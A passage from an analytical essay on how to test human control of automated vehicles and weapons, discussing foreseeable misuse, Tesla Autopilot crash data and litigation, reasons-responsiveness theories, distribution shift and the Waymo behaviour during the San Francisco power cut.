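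If Uber had openly excluded pedestrians between crossings, it would have needed a way to keep the car away from them. It had no fence and could hardly have stopped people from crossing an ordinary city road at night. Its remaining safeguard was the operator, so the question becomes one about handover. The car first alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than four metres from Herzberg. In the terms that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use, she had the authority to brake at any point, but once the alert came she had no real ability to prevent the collision. For the five seconds before the alert, avoiding the collision depended on her watching the road unprompted.

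The human-machine system therefore fails a test that includes this scenario with the operator as distracted as she actually was. It might well have passed with an attentive operator, who could have seen a person in the road and braked. A tester who assumes the operator was as attentive as her job instructions required would test a better system than the one on the road that night. To find out what Uber controlled, the tester also needs the scenario with the phone, because the company could have expected a bored operator to misuse the system by looking at one.

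## Should the test include misuse that can be foreseen?

Lawyers and engineers would call what the operator in Tempe did with her phone reasonably foreseeable misuse. A test that includes such misuse covers both the conditions in the ODD and the ways people are likely to ignore the instructions.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3 as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For "high-risk" systems, such as programs that select job applicants, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires human oversight aimed at preventing or reducing these risks. The provider must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, the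 tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Under Article 9, tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements, so they cover misuse only through those requirements.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act affects cars only indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take these duties into account when it writes vehicle rules. The Act doesn't cover systems for purely military use.

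ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, gives carmakers more specific guidance. It covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken but its design or specification is inadequate. Misuse can cause such a danger directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town, or indirectly, as when a driver stops watching the road and so can't step in. Under the standard, carmakers should look for foreseeable misuse of both kinds and show, by analysis and testing, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

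### Inattention, use in the wrong place, and abuse

A driver whose attention drifts while the car steers has usually not decided to let it. Long stretches without incident make people stop watching, and a maker can expect this even of careful drivers. Using the system outside its design conditions normally involves a choice, though often a badly informed one, as when a driver switches on a motorway system on a country road because it seems to work there. Someone who deliberately abuses the system, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand, knows what the safeguard is for and defeats it.

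ISO 21448 excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. The AI Act's definition has no such exception. It depends on whether the behaviour is foreseeable, and deliberate behaviour often is. A tester who follows the standard would therefore leave the weight on the wheel out of the test, while one who applies the Act's definition would include it if enough drivers were likely to try it.

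The kinds of misuse also overlap. A driver may use a system on the wrong road and also look away, which makes it hard to decide which misuse a test should reproduce. Both occurred in one of the best-documented cases.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale, meaning that it assists a driver who must supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating it on 13 August 2021. NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* attributes the investigation to an accumulation of crashes.

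NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, for instance because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data. They sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path | 211 |
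| The car lost its grip on a slippery road and left the road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes mostly involved inattention. They include all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, which killed 14 people. The crashes on slippery roads happened outside the design conditions, since Tesla had recommended against using Autopilot on such roads. The accidental cancellations don't fit either description well. These drivers turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and they seem not to have noticed.

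NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work this out. It was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in 8. At 110 km/h a car covers about 153 metres in five seconds, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², stops in about 113 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided most of the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of the drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before the impact.

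These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for an engaged driver. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that does so much of the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver nudge the wheel and then resumed steering. Autopilot resisted the nudge and switched Autosteer off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The name "Autopilot" also suggests that they don't need to take part.

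The counts probably miss some crashes, because Tesla receives crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 involved airbags. The files also leave out all the cases where Autopilot braked in time for a driver who wasn't looking. The files are therefore evidence that the car and an inattentive driver can fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

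Tesla recalled the cars on 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* that in certain circumstances the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was new software that added warnings and checks. According to Teslarati, a news site about the company, the software could also eventually suspend a driver from Autosteer for repeatedly failing to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the software by January 2026.

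### The same car with two drivers

Suppose two cars have software that fails to detect a lorry standing across a motorway lane, even though the lorry is visible for eight seconds. Only one of the cars can reliably detect where its driver is looking.

| Driver in the scenario | Car with weak checks on the driver | Car with strong checks on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Passes, because the driver brakes | Passes, because the driver brakes |
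| Reading a message | Fails, because nobody brakes | Passes if a warning brings the driver back in time |

If the tester assumes an attentive driver, the car with weak checks responds to the lorry as it should, because the driver is part of the human-machine system. The same car fails if the tester includes the driver with the message, even though the software, the lorry and the correct response are the same. Assuming an attentive driver also makes the two cars look equally good, although the regulator treated the difference between them as the defect.

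A test of what Tesla controls has to let the driver vary, because Tesla sells to everybody who can buy a car. Its position is like that of the airline whose crews may or may not know about the faulty fuel gauge. If the question is instead what one driver controlled on one trip, the driver's attention belongs to the mechanism, and the tester should hold it fixed.

The tester also has to decide how inattentive the driver should be, because a car could pass with a driver who glances down for two seconds and fail with one who is asleep. Suppose a warning always gets the driver's eyes back on the road five seconds after a hazard comes into view. The driver would then have five seconds or more to react in the 19 crashes with the longest visibility, up to five seconds in the next 40, and no time in the other 50. Records of how long drivers look away would help to set the level of inattention. Crash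 files alone can't, because they include only drivers who looked away at the wrong moment.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

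In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the appeal.

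McGee was inattentive, and he was also on a road for which Autosteer was not intended. Tesla's recall report, in excerpts quoted by webBikeWorld, describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no intersections, unless the city-streets version is in use. A test limited to the ODD would exclude his trip because of the road, even if it included inattentive drivers. A test that includes foreseeable misuse has to combine inattention with use on the wrong road, because a driver who trusts the car on such a road is presumably also more likely to look away there.

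The verdict shows that people can treat the driver's conduct as misuse and still hold the maker responsible for part of the result. It isn't a test of control, though. The jury applied Florida's law on defective products and warnings, and a jury can find a company partly responsible without forming a view on what the car would have done in other scenarios.

### Whose reasons should the system follow?

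In ordinary use, the driver, the maker and the public mostly want the same thing from a car. When someone misuses it, their wishes conflict, and the tester has to decide whose reasons determine the reference answer. The tracking condition doesn't settle this, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. By that standard, the weapon in their example of the unlawful attack meets the condition because it follows its commander's reasons, and a weapon that refused the order might fail it.

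Veluwenkamp (2022) traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is the reason for which somebody acts. On a common account, it is a state of mind made up of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. She could also go wrong by knowing that it will rain but failing to see this as a reason to take an umbrella.

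A driver who looks at his phone because he believes the car will detect everything makes the same kind of mistake Alida made about the weather. He has a motivating reason to relax, but the facts don't support it. The regulator found this mistake on a large scale, reporting a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

The two readings mark the same misuse scenarios in opposite ways.

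| Scenario | What the system does | Marked by what the user wants at that moment | Marked by normative reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commander orders an unlawful attack | Attacks | Right | Wrong |
| A commander orders an unlawful attack | Refuses | Wrong | Right |
| A driver reads messages on a motorway | Drives on in silence | Right | Wrong |
| A driver reads messages on a motorway | Warns the driver, then slows to a stop | Wrong | Right |

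Veluwenkamp defends the normative reading by appealing to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which the tracking condition is based. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on her motivating reasons every day, but she isn't in control because she can't respond to her reasons for stopping, such as her health or her job. If acting on one's motivating reasons were enough for control, the theory would count her as in control, which is the opposite of what Fischer and Ravizza designed it to do.

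This argument is convincing, and it matters for how people run tests. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 Tesla drivers for remarks about safety and trust. They counted the car as tracking a driver's reasons when it did what the driver expected. In all 37 instances where drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had not done what they expected. One of the positive remarks came from a driver who did not want "to be bothered with changing lanes" and was happy to leave it to the car. This method is a sensible way to study how drivers feel about their cars, but it would give the wrong result as a test of control over misuse, because a car that lets a complacent driver stay complacent is doing what that driver expects.

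However, the normative reading has an awkward consequence. If the weapon fails the tracking condition when it carries out the unlawful order, and tracking is necessary for meaningful human control, then nobody had such control over the attack. Yet the commander planned the attack, got what she wanted, and is plainly to blame.

One solution is to treat the commander as part of the system being tested. A thief has guidance control over a theft even though he acts against good reasons, because he understands those reasons and would have acted on them in some other scenario, such as if the owner were a friend. The commander likewise understands that the law is a reason not to attack, and she might have called off the attack if the civilians had been from her own country. The system of commander and weapon therefore has the capacity to respond correctly, even though it responds wrongly in this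 scenario. A tester can mark the scenario as an error and still conclude that the commander had control.

Veluwenkamp prefers a different solution, in which tracking only requires the system to respond to the right reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone determines who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, so that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everybody else. On such a theory, a lorry blocking the road would give the driver, the engineer and the regulator the same reason to want the car to brake, and we couldn't tell from its braking which of them controls it. Veluwenkamp also considers denying that reasons are agent-neutral, or keeping to motivating reasons. But the first would make the theory of control depend on a disputed view in ethics, and the second would separate it from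 the theory that made it plausible.

### From a driver's intention to society's norms

A driver reading messages wants to finish reading but also to get home alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, propose ordering such reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. An intention to brake or steer right is proximal, meaning simple and near to the action. A plan to drive home is more distal, and a society's norms and values, such as traffic law, are further away still. The order is relative, with no unit of distance.

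Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. The car did respond to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But he had left the controls alone for a long time, which conflicted with his intention to arrive safely, and the car couldn't detect that conflict. It didn't detect the lorry either, or that the driver was in no position to step in. They suggest that the car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he didn't react to its warnings.

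Most of the disagreement about whose reasons count therefore disappears in the case of inattention. The driver's plan to get home, the other drivers' interests and the law are all reasons for a warning, and the only reason against it is the driver's passing wish to keep reading. If the tester looks beyond that wish, motivating reasons give the same answer as normative ones. The commander's case is harder because her whole plan is unlawful, so looking at her more distal intentions doesn't help, and the tester has to consider someone else's.

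Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple policy for such conflicts. The system responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. They illustrate it with two drivers who approach a wrecked car on a foggy night. Lucy is steering by hand and hasn't seen the wreck. Her car swerves around it, because her intention to drive straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John is on autopilot, sees the accident and wants to drive past. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

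Under this policy a weapon would have to refuse the unlawful order, so the weapon that Santoni de Sio judged in 2018 to satisfy the tracking condition would fail it. He and Mecacci don't insist on the policy, and they accept that others might give the user more freedom. The policy calls for caution because it ranks reasons by distance and not by weight. If John had been driving a badly bleeding child to hospital, a car that forced him to stop at the wreck would have followed the policy and done something terrible. A society's norms can also be unjust. Veluwenkamp points out that people can have both motivating and normative reasons at every distance, so being further from the action doesn't make a reason good.

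Refusals also need testing. A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake, and a car that stops for every suspected lapse of attention may stop in a dangerous place. The range should include, for each misuse scenario, a similar scenario without misuse, such as a driver who glances at the mirror, to check that the system lets the user carry on.

### Does this blame makers for what users do?

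Tesla's supporters think courts are already going too far in this direction. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), a lawyer for the foundation points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that the $200 million award against Tesla therefore has no legal basis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies object to a duty to fit cars with features that aren't standard in the industry. The corresponding objection to a test of control is that failing the car because McGee chose to reach for his phone holds engineers responsible for a decision they didn't make.

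The objection rests on a confusion between failing the test and being to blame. A failed test shows that the car and its driver together didn't respond to a reason for braking, but not who is to blame, and the manufacturer and the driver can both be. The tracing condition can assign the driver a share. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracing with a drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. McGee could not have braked for something he didn't see, but he had chosen to take his eyes off the road. The jury's division of blame, a third to Tesla and two thirds to McGee, fits this reasoning, although the tracing condition doesn't give percentages.

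A user's share of the responsibility depends on what the user was in a position to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty not to make this check unreasonably difficult. If somebody had secretly drugged a driver's tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person. Nobody did that to the Autopilot drivers, but a misleading name and a car that doesn't warn them when they stop paying attention make the check harder. A driver's signature on the terms and conditions is poor evidence that the driver understood the risk, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn in particular about manufacturers who know the limits of the car and of human attention but use those terms to shift all responsibility to the driver.

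The foundation's complaint is stronger on punitive damages, which are for bad conduct. A car can fail a test that includes misuse without anyone having behaved badly. Whether a maker deserves punishment depends on what it knew about the misuse, and when. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

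### Foreseeable by whom, and at what date?

A maker can foresee a kind of behaviour, such as some drivers no longer watching a car that steers itself, even though nobody could have predicted that McGee would drop his phone on that road that afternoon. The description of that behaviour has to be broad enough to cover people the maker has never met, but narrow enough to suggest a situation to test. "Drivers make mistakes" is always foreseeable but too broad to help a tester choose a scenario.

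Foreseeable misuse should mean the misuse a competent maker would have expected after taking reasonable steps to find out how people use the product. This is fairer than counting only what the maker actually foresaw, which would let a company narrow the test by not looking. A company that collects data from its cars can find out more than a regulator or a smaller competitor, so the standard should be higher for it. The company is then partly responsible for gaps in its data, such as the crashes in which no airbag fired.

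The date at which foreseeability is judged matters just as much. NHTSA had 956 crashes to look back on when it wrote of "foreseeable misuse" in April 2024, so its judgment doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen the misuse when the first cars with Autosteer went on sale. For the crash in Key Largo, the relevant date is April 2019 at the latest. By then Tesla had defended itself over the fatal crash of 2016 by arguing that the driver hadn't been monitoring the car properly, so it can hardly claim that inattention was unforeseeable in 2019. The regulator's comparison with other makers comes from an investigation that began in 2021, so it doesn't show whether better checks on the driver were already standard in 2019 and can't settle the Chamber's objection.

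A regulator deciding whether the cars may stay on the road should use what people know today about misuse. The range of situations in the test can therefore grow after a car is sold, and a car that passed in 2016 may fail in 2024 with the same software. This would be hard on a lift maker, who would have to send out mechanics, but less hard on a company that keeps some control over its cars long after the sale and can update the software in two million of them over the air.

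Each remedy also creates new opportunities for misuse. When the regulator opened a further inquiry in 2024 into whether the recall had worked, it tested the cars with the camera obscured and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Cars with the new software had also been involved in at least 20 crashes, but it's hard to conclude much from that number without knowing how many there would have been otherwise. ISO 21448 would probably exclude a driver who covers the camera on purpose, because he is abusing the system. But dirt or a badly placed sun visor might also block the camera, and the car would have to cope in the same way. A tester can therefore include a covered camera without deciding whether the driver is to blame.

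## Should the test reach conditions unlike the training data?

Dirt on a camera lens, fog, or a street full of people in carnival costumes may give a car's software images unlike any it learned from. Engineers call such a difference between a system's training data and the conditions it meets in use "distribution shift". A test that includes these conditions checks whether the system still responds to a reason when the facts behind that reason reach its sensors in an unfamiliar form.

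### How the world can differ from the data

Suppose a car has to judge whether a person on the kerb is about to step into the road. The input x is the camera picture, and the correct answer y is yes or no. The training data are many pairs of x and y. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is correct, and P(y | x) how likely an answer is to be correct for a given input.

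In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a car that learned to drive in sunny Phoenix starts work in a foggy city. Its camera images are greyer, but a pedestrian with one foot off the kerb is as likely to cross as before.

In label shift, P(y) changes, while the people who are about to cross look the way they always did. Suppose 1 in 200 people on the kerb steps out in the training data. Of those who do, 80% lean forward first, and of those who don't, 10% lean forward anyway. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person who leans forward will step out is

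0.005 × 0.8 / (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9%.

Outside a stadium after a match, where 1 person in 10 steps out, the same calculation gives 47%. If the car is supposed to slow down whenever the chance is above 10%, it should slow down for a fan who leans forward. But it still estimates the chance at 3.9%, as it learned to in training, so it doesn't slow down.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Most American cities allow drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City prohibits this unless a sign allows it. A car trained in Los Angeles could therefore turn illegally at a red light in Manhattan when its input is identical to one for which turning was correct in Los Angeles.

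The form of the shift affects the reference answers. Under covariate shift, the tester can reuse the old answers. Under label shift, the car should still brake for a fan who steps out, but it should be more cautious before anyone moves. Under concept shift, the tester has to replace the answers. No software could get both Los Angeles and Manhattan right from the picture alone, because the picture is the same in both cities. Somebody has to supply the car's location and the local rule, so a wrong turn in Manhattan may be the fault of the people who sent the car there without that information.

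### Unfamiliar conditions inside the design domain

The ODD describes the conditions the designers meant the system to handle. Some of these can be missing from the training data, which contain only what somebody happened to collect, and the data can also include conditions outside the ODD. The table shows examples for the small-town shuttle from earlier, whose ODD allows only daylight and at most light rain, assuming that its maker bought some of the training recordings from a company in a colder place.

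| | Training data contain it | Training data don't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A cyclist on a dry afternoon | A cyclist carrying a ladder |
| Outside the ODD | Snow at midnight | A flooded street |

A test limited to the operational design domain (ODD) includes the cyclist with the ladder and leaves out the snow, although the software may cope better with the snow. Unfamiliar conditions don't correspond to close scenarios or to misuse either. A faint reflection on the lens changes the street very little, so it belongs to a close scenario, but the training pictures may contain nothing like it. A camera that watches the driver may have learned from thousands of examples of misuse, such as people looking at their phones, but from nobody properly using the system while wearing a surgical mask.

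The top right-hand cell also contains many more cases than a single example suggests. Even if no two scenes were alike, a million training scenes would cover only about a tenth of the nearly ten million combinations in the earlier ten-factor example. The data may include many rainy scenes and many cyclists with trailers but no cyclist with a trailer in the rain. Most combinations of conditions in a large ODD are therefore new to the software, and developers rely on it to generalise. Before running any tests, a tester can at least look for the coarser gaps by counting the training examples for each condition listed in the ODD.

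### Equal scores, different reasons

Developers normally test trained software on data that they set aside before training. These held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they share the same coincidental patterns. If nearly all the wolf pictures in a dataset contain snow, nearly all the wolf pictures held out for testing will contain it too.

A developer might have two pedestrian detectors that each find 99% of the people in the held-out data. One relies on body shape and misses people hidden under large umbrellas, while the other relies on leg movement and misses people who are standing still. Their scores give the developer no reason to prefer either. If the shuttle then starts running in a district where 30% of the people in the street ride electric scooters and keep their legs still, the shape detector will still find about 99% of the people there, but the leg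 detector will find only about 70%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The team trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers used in training, and then ran what they called stress tests on the resulting models. One set of models, which looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina, did about equally well on ordinary held-out photographs but differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The team found the same pattern in object recognition, language processing and predictions from health records.

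These models are old, so their results don't show how much today's driving software varies from one training run to the next. But the same problem arises with any kind of model whenever the data are compatible with several ways of getting the answer. *CARE-Drive* reports a recent parallel, although it varied the instructions rather than the training. With short explanations, GPT-4.1 scored the same on the empty road under both reasoning methods. With a car approaching and no limit on the explanation, it overtook about three times as often under one method as under the other. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the equal scores.

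Underspecification matters for control because it can leave to chance which features a system relies on. If the system with the leg detector hits somebody on a scooter, the cause may be a random number used at the start of training, and no engineer ever preferred legs to shapes. This doesn't excuse the developer. One who knows about underspecification and still chooses a model by held-out score alone is in much the same position as Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser. But the system may fail to track the reasons its makers had in mind even if it passes every test they ran.

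The argument supports including enough unfamiliar scenarios to tell such models apart, which is far fewer than all of them. To find useful scenarios, testers can train several copies of the system, run them on many unusual scenes and pick the scenes on which they disagree. At least one copy must be wrong on each of these scenes, and testers can tell this without a reference answer. The method misses mistakes that all the copies make, which can happen when they learned from the same data.

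### A range without an edge

The other ranges have boundaries, though people dispute where they lie, but "unlike the training data" covers everything except a finite collection of recordings. A colour picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures has about 15 million digits. Almost every picture the car takes is literally new. To call only some of them unfamiliar, a tester needs a measure of how far a picture is from the training data. This raises the earlier problem with closeness again, with distance now measured from the training data instead of from one afternoon on one street.

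Every system fails somewhere in this range, and so does every person. Somebody who learned to drive in Arizona may never have driven on ice, but nobody concludes that she lacks control of her car on a dry road in Phoenix. A test that required the right response everywhere would fail her along with the best and the worst automated cars, so a regulator could not use it to decide which cars to allow on the road.

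Replacing pass or fail with a score helps only to a limited extent, because the score depends on the mix of scenes. Suppose car X responds correctly in 90% of fog scenes and 50% of flooded-street scenes, while car Y does so in 60% and 80%. If four fifths of the scenes are fog and the rest are floods, X scores 82% and Y scores 64%. If four fifths are floods, X scores 58% and Y scores 76%. Within an ODD, the tester can weight scenes by how often the vehicle will meet them, but for conditions outside the training data there may be no record of how often they occur.

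Outsiders often don't know what the training data were. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for GPT-4.1, the model used in *CARE-Drive*, so nobody outside the company can say whether a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines was new to the model. A regulator could demand access to the data, but a carmaker that builds on another company's model may not have access either.

These are good objections to an unlimited range, so the tester has to narrow it somehow. But they don't justify testing only in familiar conditions, because such a test couldn't have distinguished the two pedestrian detectors.

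### Only where the same reasons apply

Testers can limit the range by including only shifts that leave the human reasons unchanged. A child in a snowstorm is as good a reason to brake as a child in sunshine, so snow belongs in the test. Random camera noise should be left out because it contains no reason of any kind. This limit fits the tracking condition well and saves work, since the reference answers from ordinary conditions still apply.

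How many scenarios drop out of the test depends on how one describes the reasons. Suppose a traffic light has lost power. If the driver's reason for going is "the light is green", that reason is absent and the scenario drops out. If the reason is "it's my turn and nobody is in the way", it still applies and the scenario stays in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ordering of reasons, from a driver's momentary intentions to a society's norms, explains the difference. Momentary intentions change with every new situation, but norms such as "don't run people over" hardly ever change, so almost no scenarios drop out when the reasons are described as norms.

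The more general description is better for a test of control, because people who send a car into a city want it to avoid collisions whether or not the lights work. Under that description, though, the limit does little to narrow the range, since a child can be hard to see in endless ways and is a reason to brake in all of them. The limit also shouldn't exclude concept shift altogether. A car that follows Los Angeles rules in Manhattan is dangerous, even though the tester has to write a new reference answer to detect the problem.

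### Only where the cause is known

A tester could instead include only shifts whose cause someone can identify, such as fog, a replacement camera, roadworks or a new type of scooter. Engineers can list such causes, estimate how common they are and ask the people responsible what they did about each. The result is also relevant to tracing, because a maker who knew the cause was in a position to understand the danger.

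As with foreseeable misuse, the list should include the shifts a competent maker would have found, not only those this maker found. It will still miss shifts that nobody has thought of, such as a coincidence in the training pictures that the developers overlooked. Comparing several trained copies of the system can uncover some of these even if nobody has identified the cause.

The same named cause can cover events of very different sizes. "Traffic lights may lose power" covers both a blown fuse at one junction and a blackout across a third of a city. A manufacturer could prepare carefully for the blown fuse and still have no idea what its fleet will do in the blackout.

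### Counting a stop or a call for help as correct

A driver from Arizona who isn't good at driving on ice can still be in control of her car if she notices the ice and stays at home, or pulls over and rings somebody. If a test accepts the equivalent from a machine, the machine can pass in conditions that nobody listed by recognising that it can't handle them and doing something safe.

The first problem is that the software has to recognise unfamiliar conditions, and shift can interfere with that recognition. The husky classifier was familiar with both snow and huskies, and only the combination was new. If a classifier relies on snow, seeing a husky in snow gives it no reason to be less confident. The scenarios most worth testing are therefore those in which the system is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty, and a rule that rewards stopping won't help with them.

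Then there is the system that stops at everything. It would pass the whole range and be useless, and possibly dangerous, since a car that halts for every odd shadow on a motorway will sooner or later cause a crash. To prevent this, the test needs a price for stopping. Let p be the chance that carrying on is a serious mistake, M the harm that the mistake would do and S the harm of stopping. The system should stop if

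p × M > S.

If hitting somebody is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stop whenever p, the probability of hitting somebody, is above 1 in 10,000. This rule needs an accurate estimate of p, which usually comes from the same software that is in unfamiliar conditions. The harm from stopping, S, also varies. One stopped car in a quiet street does almost no harm, but a hundred on the route to a hospital can do a great deal, and each car may have no information about the others.

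### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

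Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the software first asks a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer such questions remotely. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

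The software could evidently handle dark lights, whether or not they were common in the training data. But the human agents had not faced so many cars sending questions at once. The individual questions may have been no harder than those the agents dealt with every week. In data terms, the agents' inputs were familiar but their frequency had changed.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Each of a fleet's 1,000 cars asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 500 requests an hour, which is work for a little over four people, and the company employs ten. In a blackout, each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten. This adds 1,200 requests an hour, bringing the total to 1,700, but ten people can answer only 1,200. At that rate, 500 cars would be waiting after an hour, and the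 next to ask would wait 25 minutes. The queue would actually grow more slowly because waiting cars make no new requests, but they would be stopped in the road.

A tester who sends one car to one dark junction would see it stop, ask for help, get an answer within a minute and drive on. The car would pass under the rule that accepts a call for help, and it would pass at each of the 7,000 junctions. The fault appears only if the scenario includes the whole fleet and the agents on duty that day. The description of the mechanism therefore matters as much here as it did for the airline with the faulty fuel gauge. If the question is what Waymo controlled, the mechanism has to include its staffing, because the company decided how many cars to run and how many people to have ready for them.

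According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first. That is hard to do if the remote staff, like the software, deal with each car as if it were alone, because an agent could then answer every question correctly and still leave the street jammed.

Waymo eventually responded to the larger situation. While city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The human-machine system recognised a reason, the need to keep the roads clear for emergency vehicles, and acted on it. How well it did so depends on how long it took, and Waymo's post doesn't give any times. The post also omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number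 of dark junctions at which cars got stuck, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings. Waymo also has an obvious interest in how people see the episode.

Its main remedy is to tell the cars about power cuts in their area, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This will presumably reduce the number of questions, but it also removes some of the checks, so a test of the new software should look for junctions where the check was useful. During the power cut, for example, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that treats the dark light there as a four-way stop and takes its turn may be driving against an officer's signal.

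### Testing weapons against an enemy who adapts

In war, the enemy creates some unfamiliar conditions deliberately, unlike the traffic light failures that might confuse a taxi. An opposing army will look for disguises, decoys or jamming signals that make a weapon go wrong, and will reuse any that work, so a condition that was very rare in the data can become common within a week.

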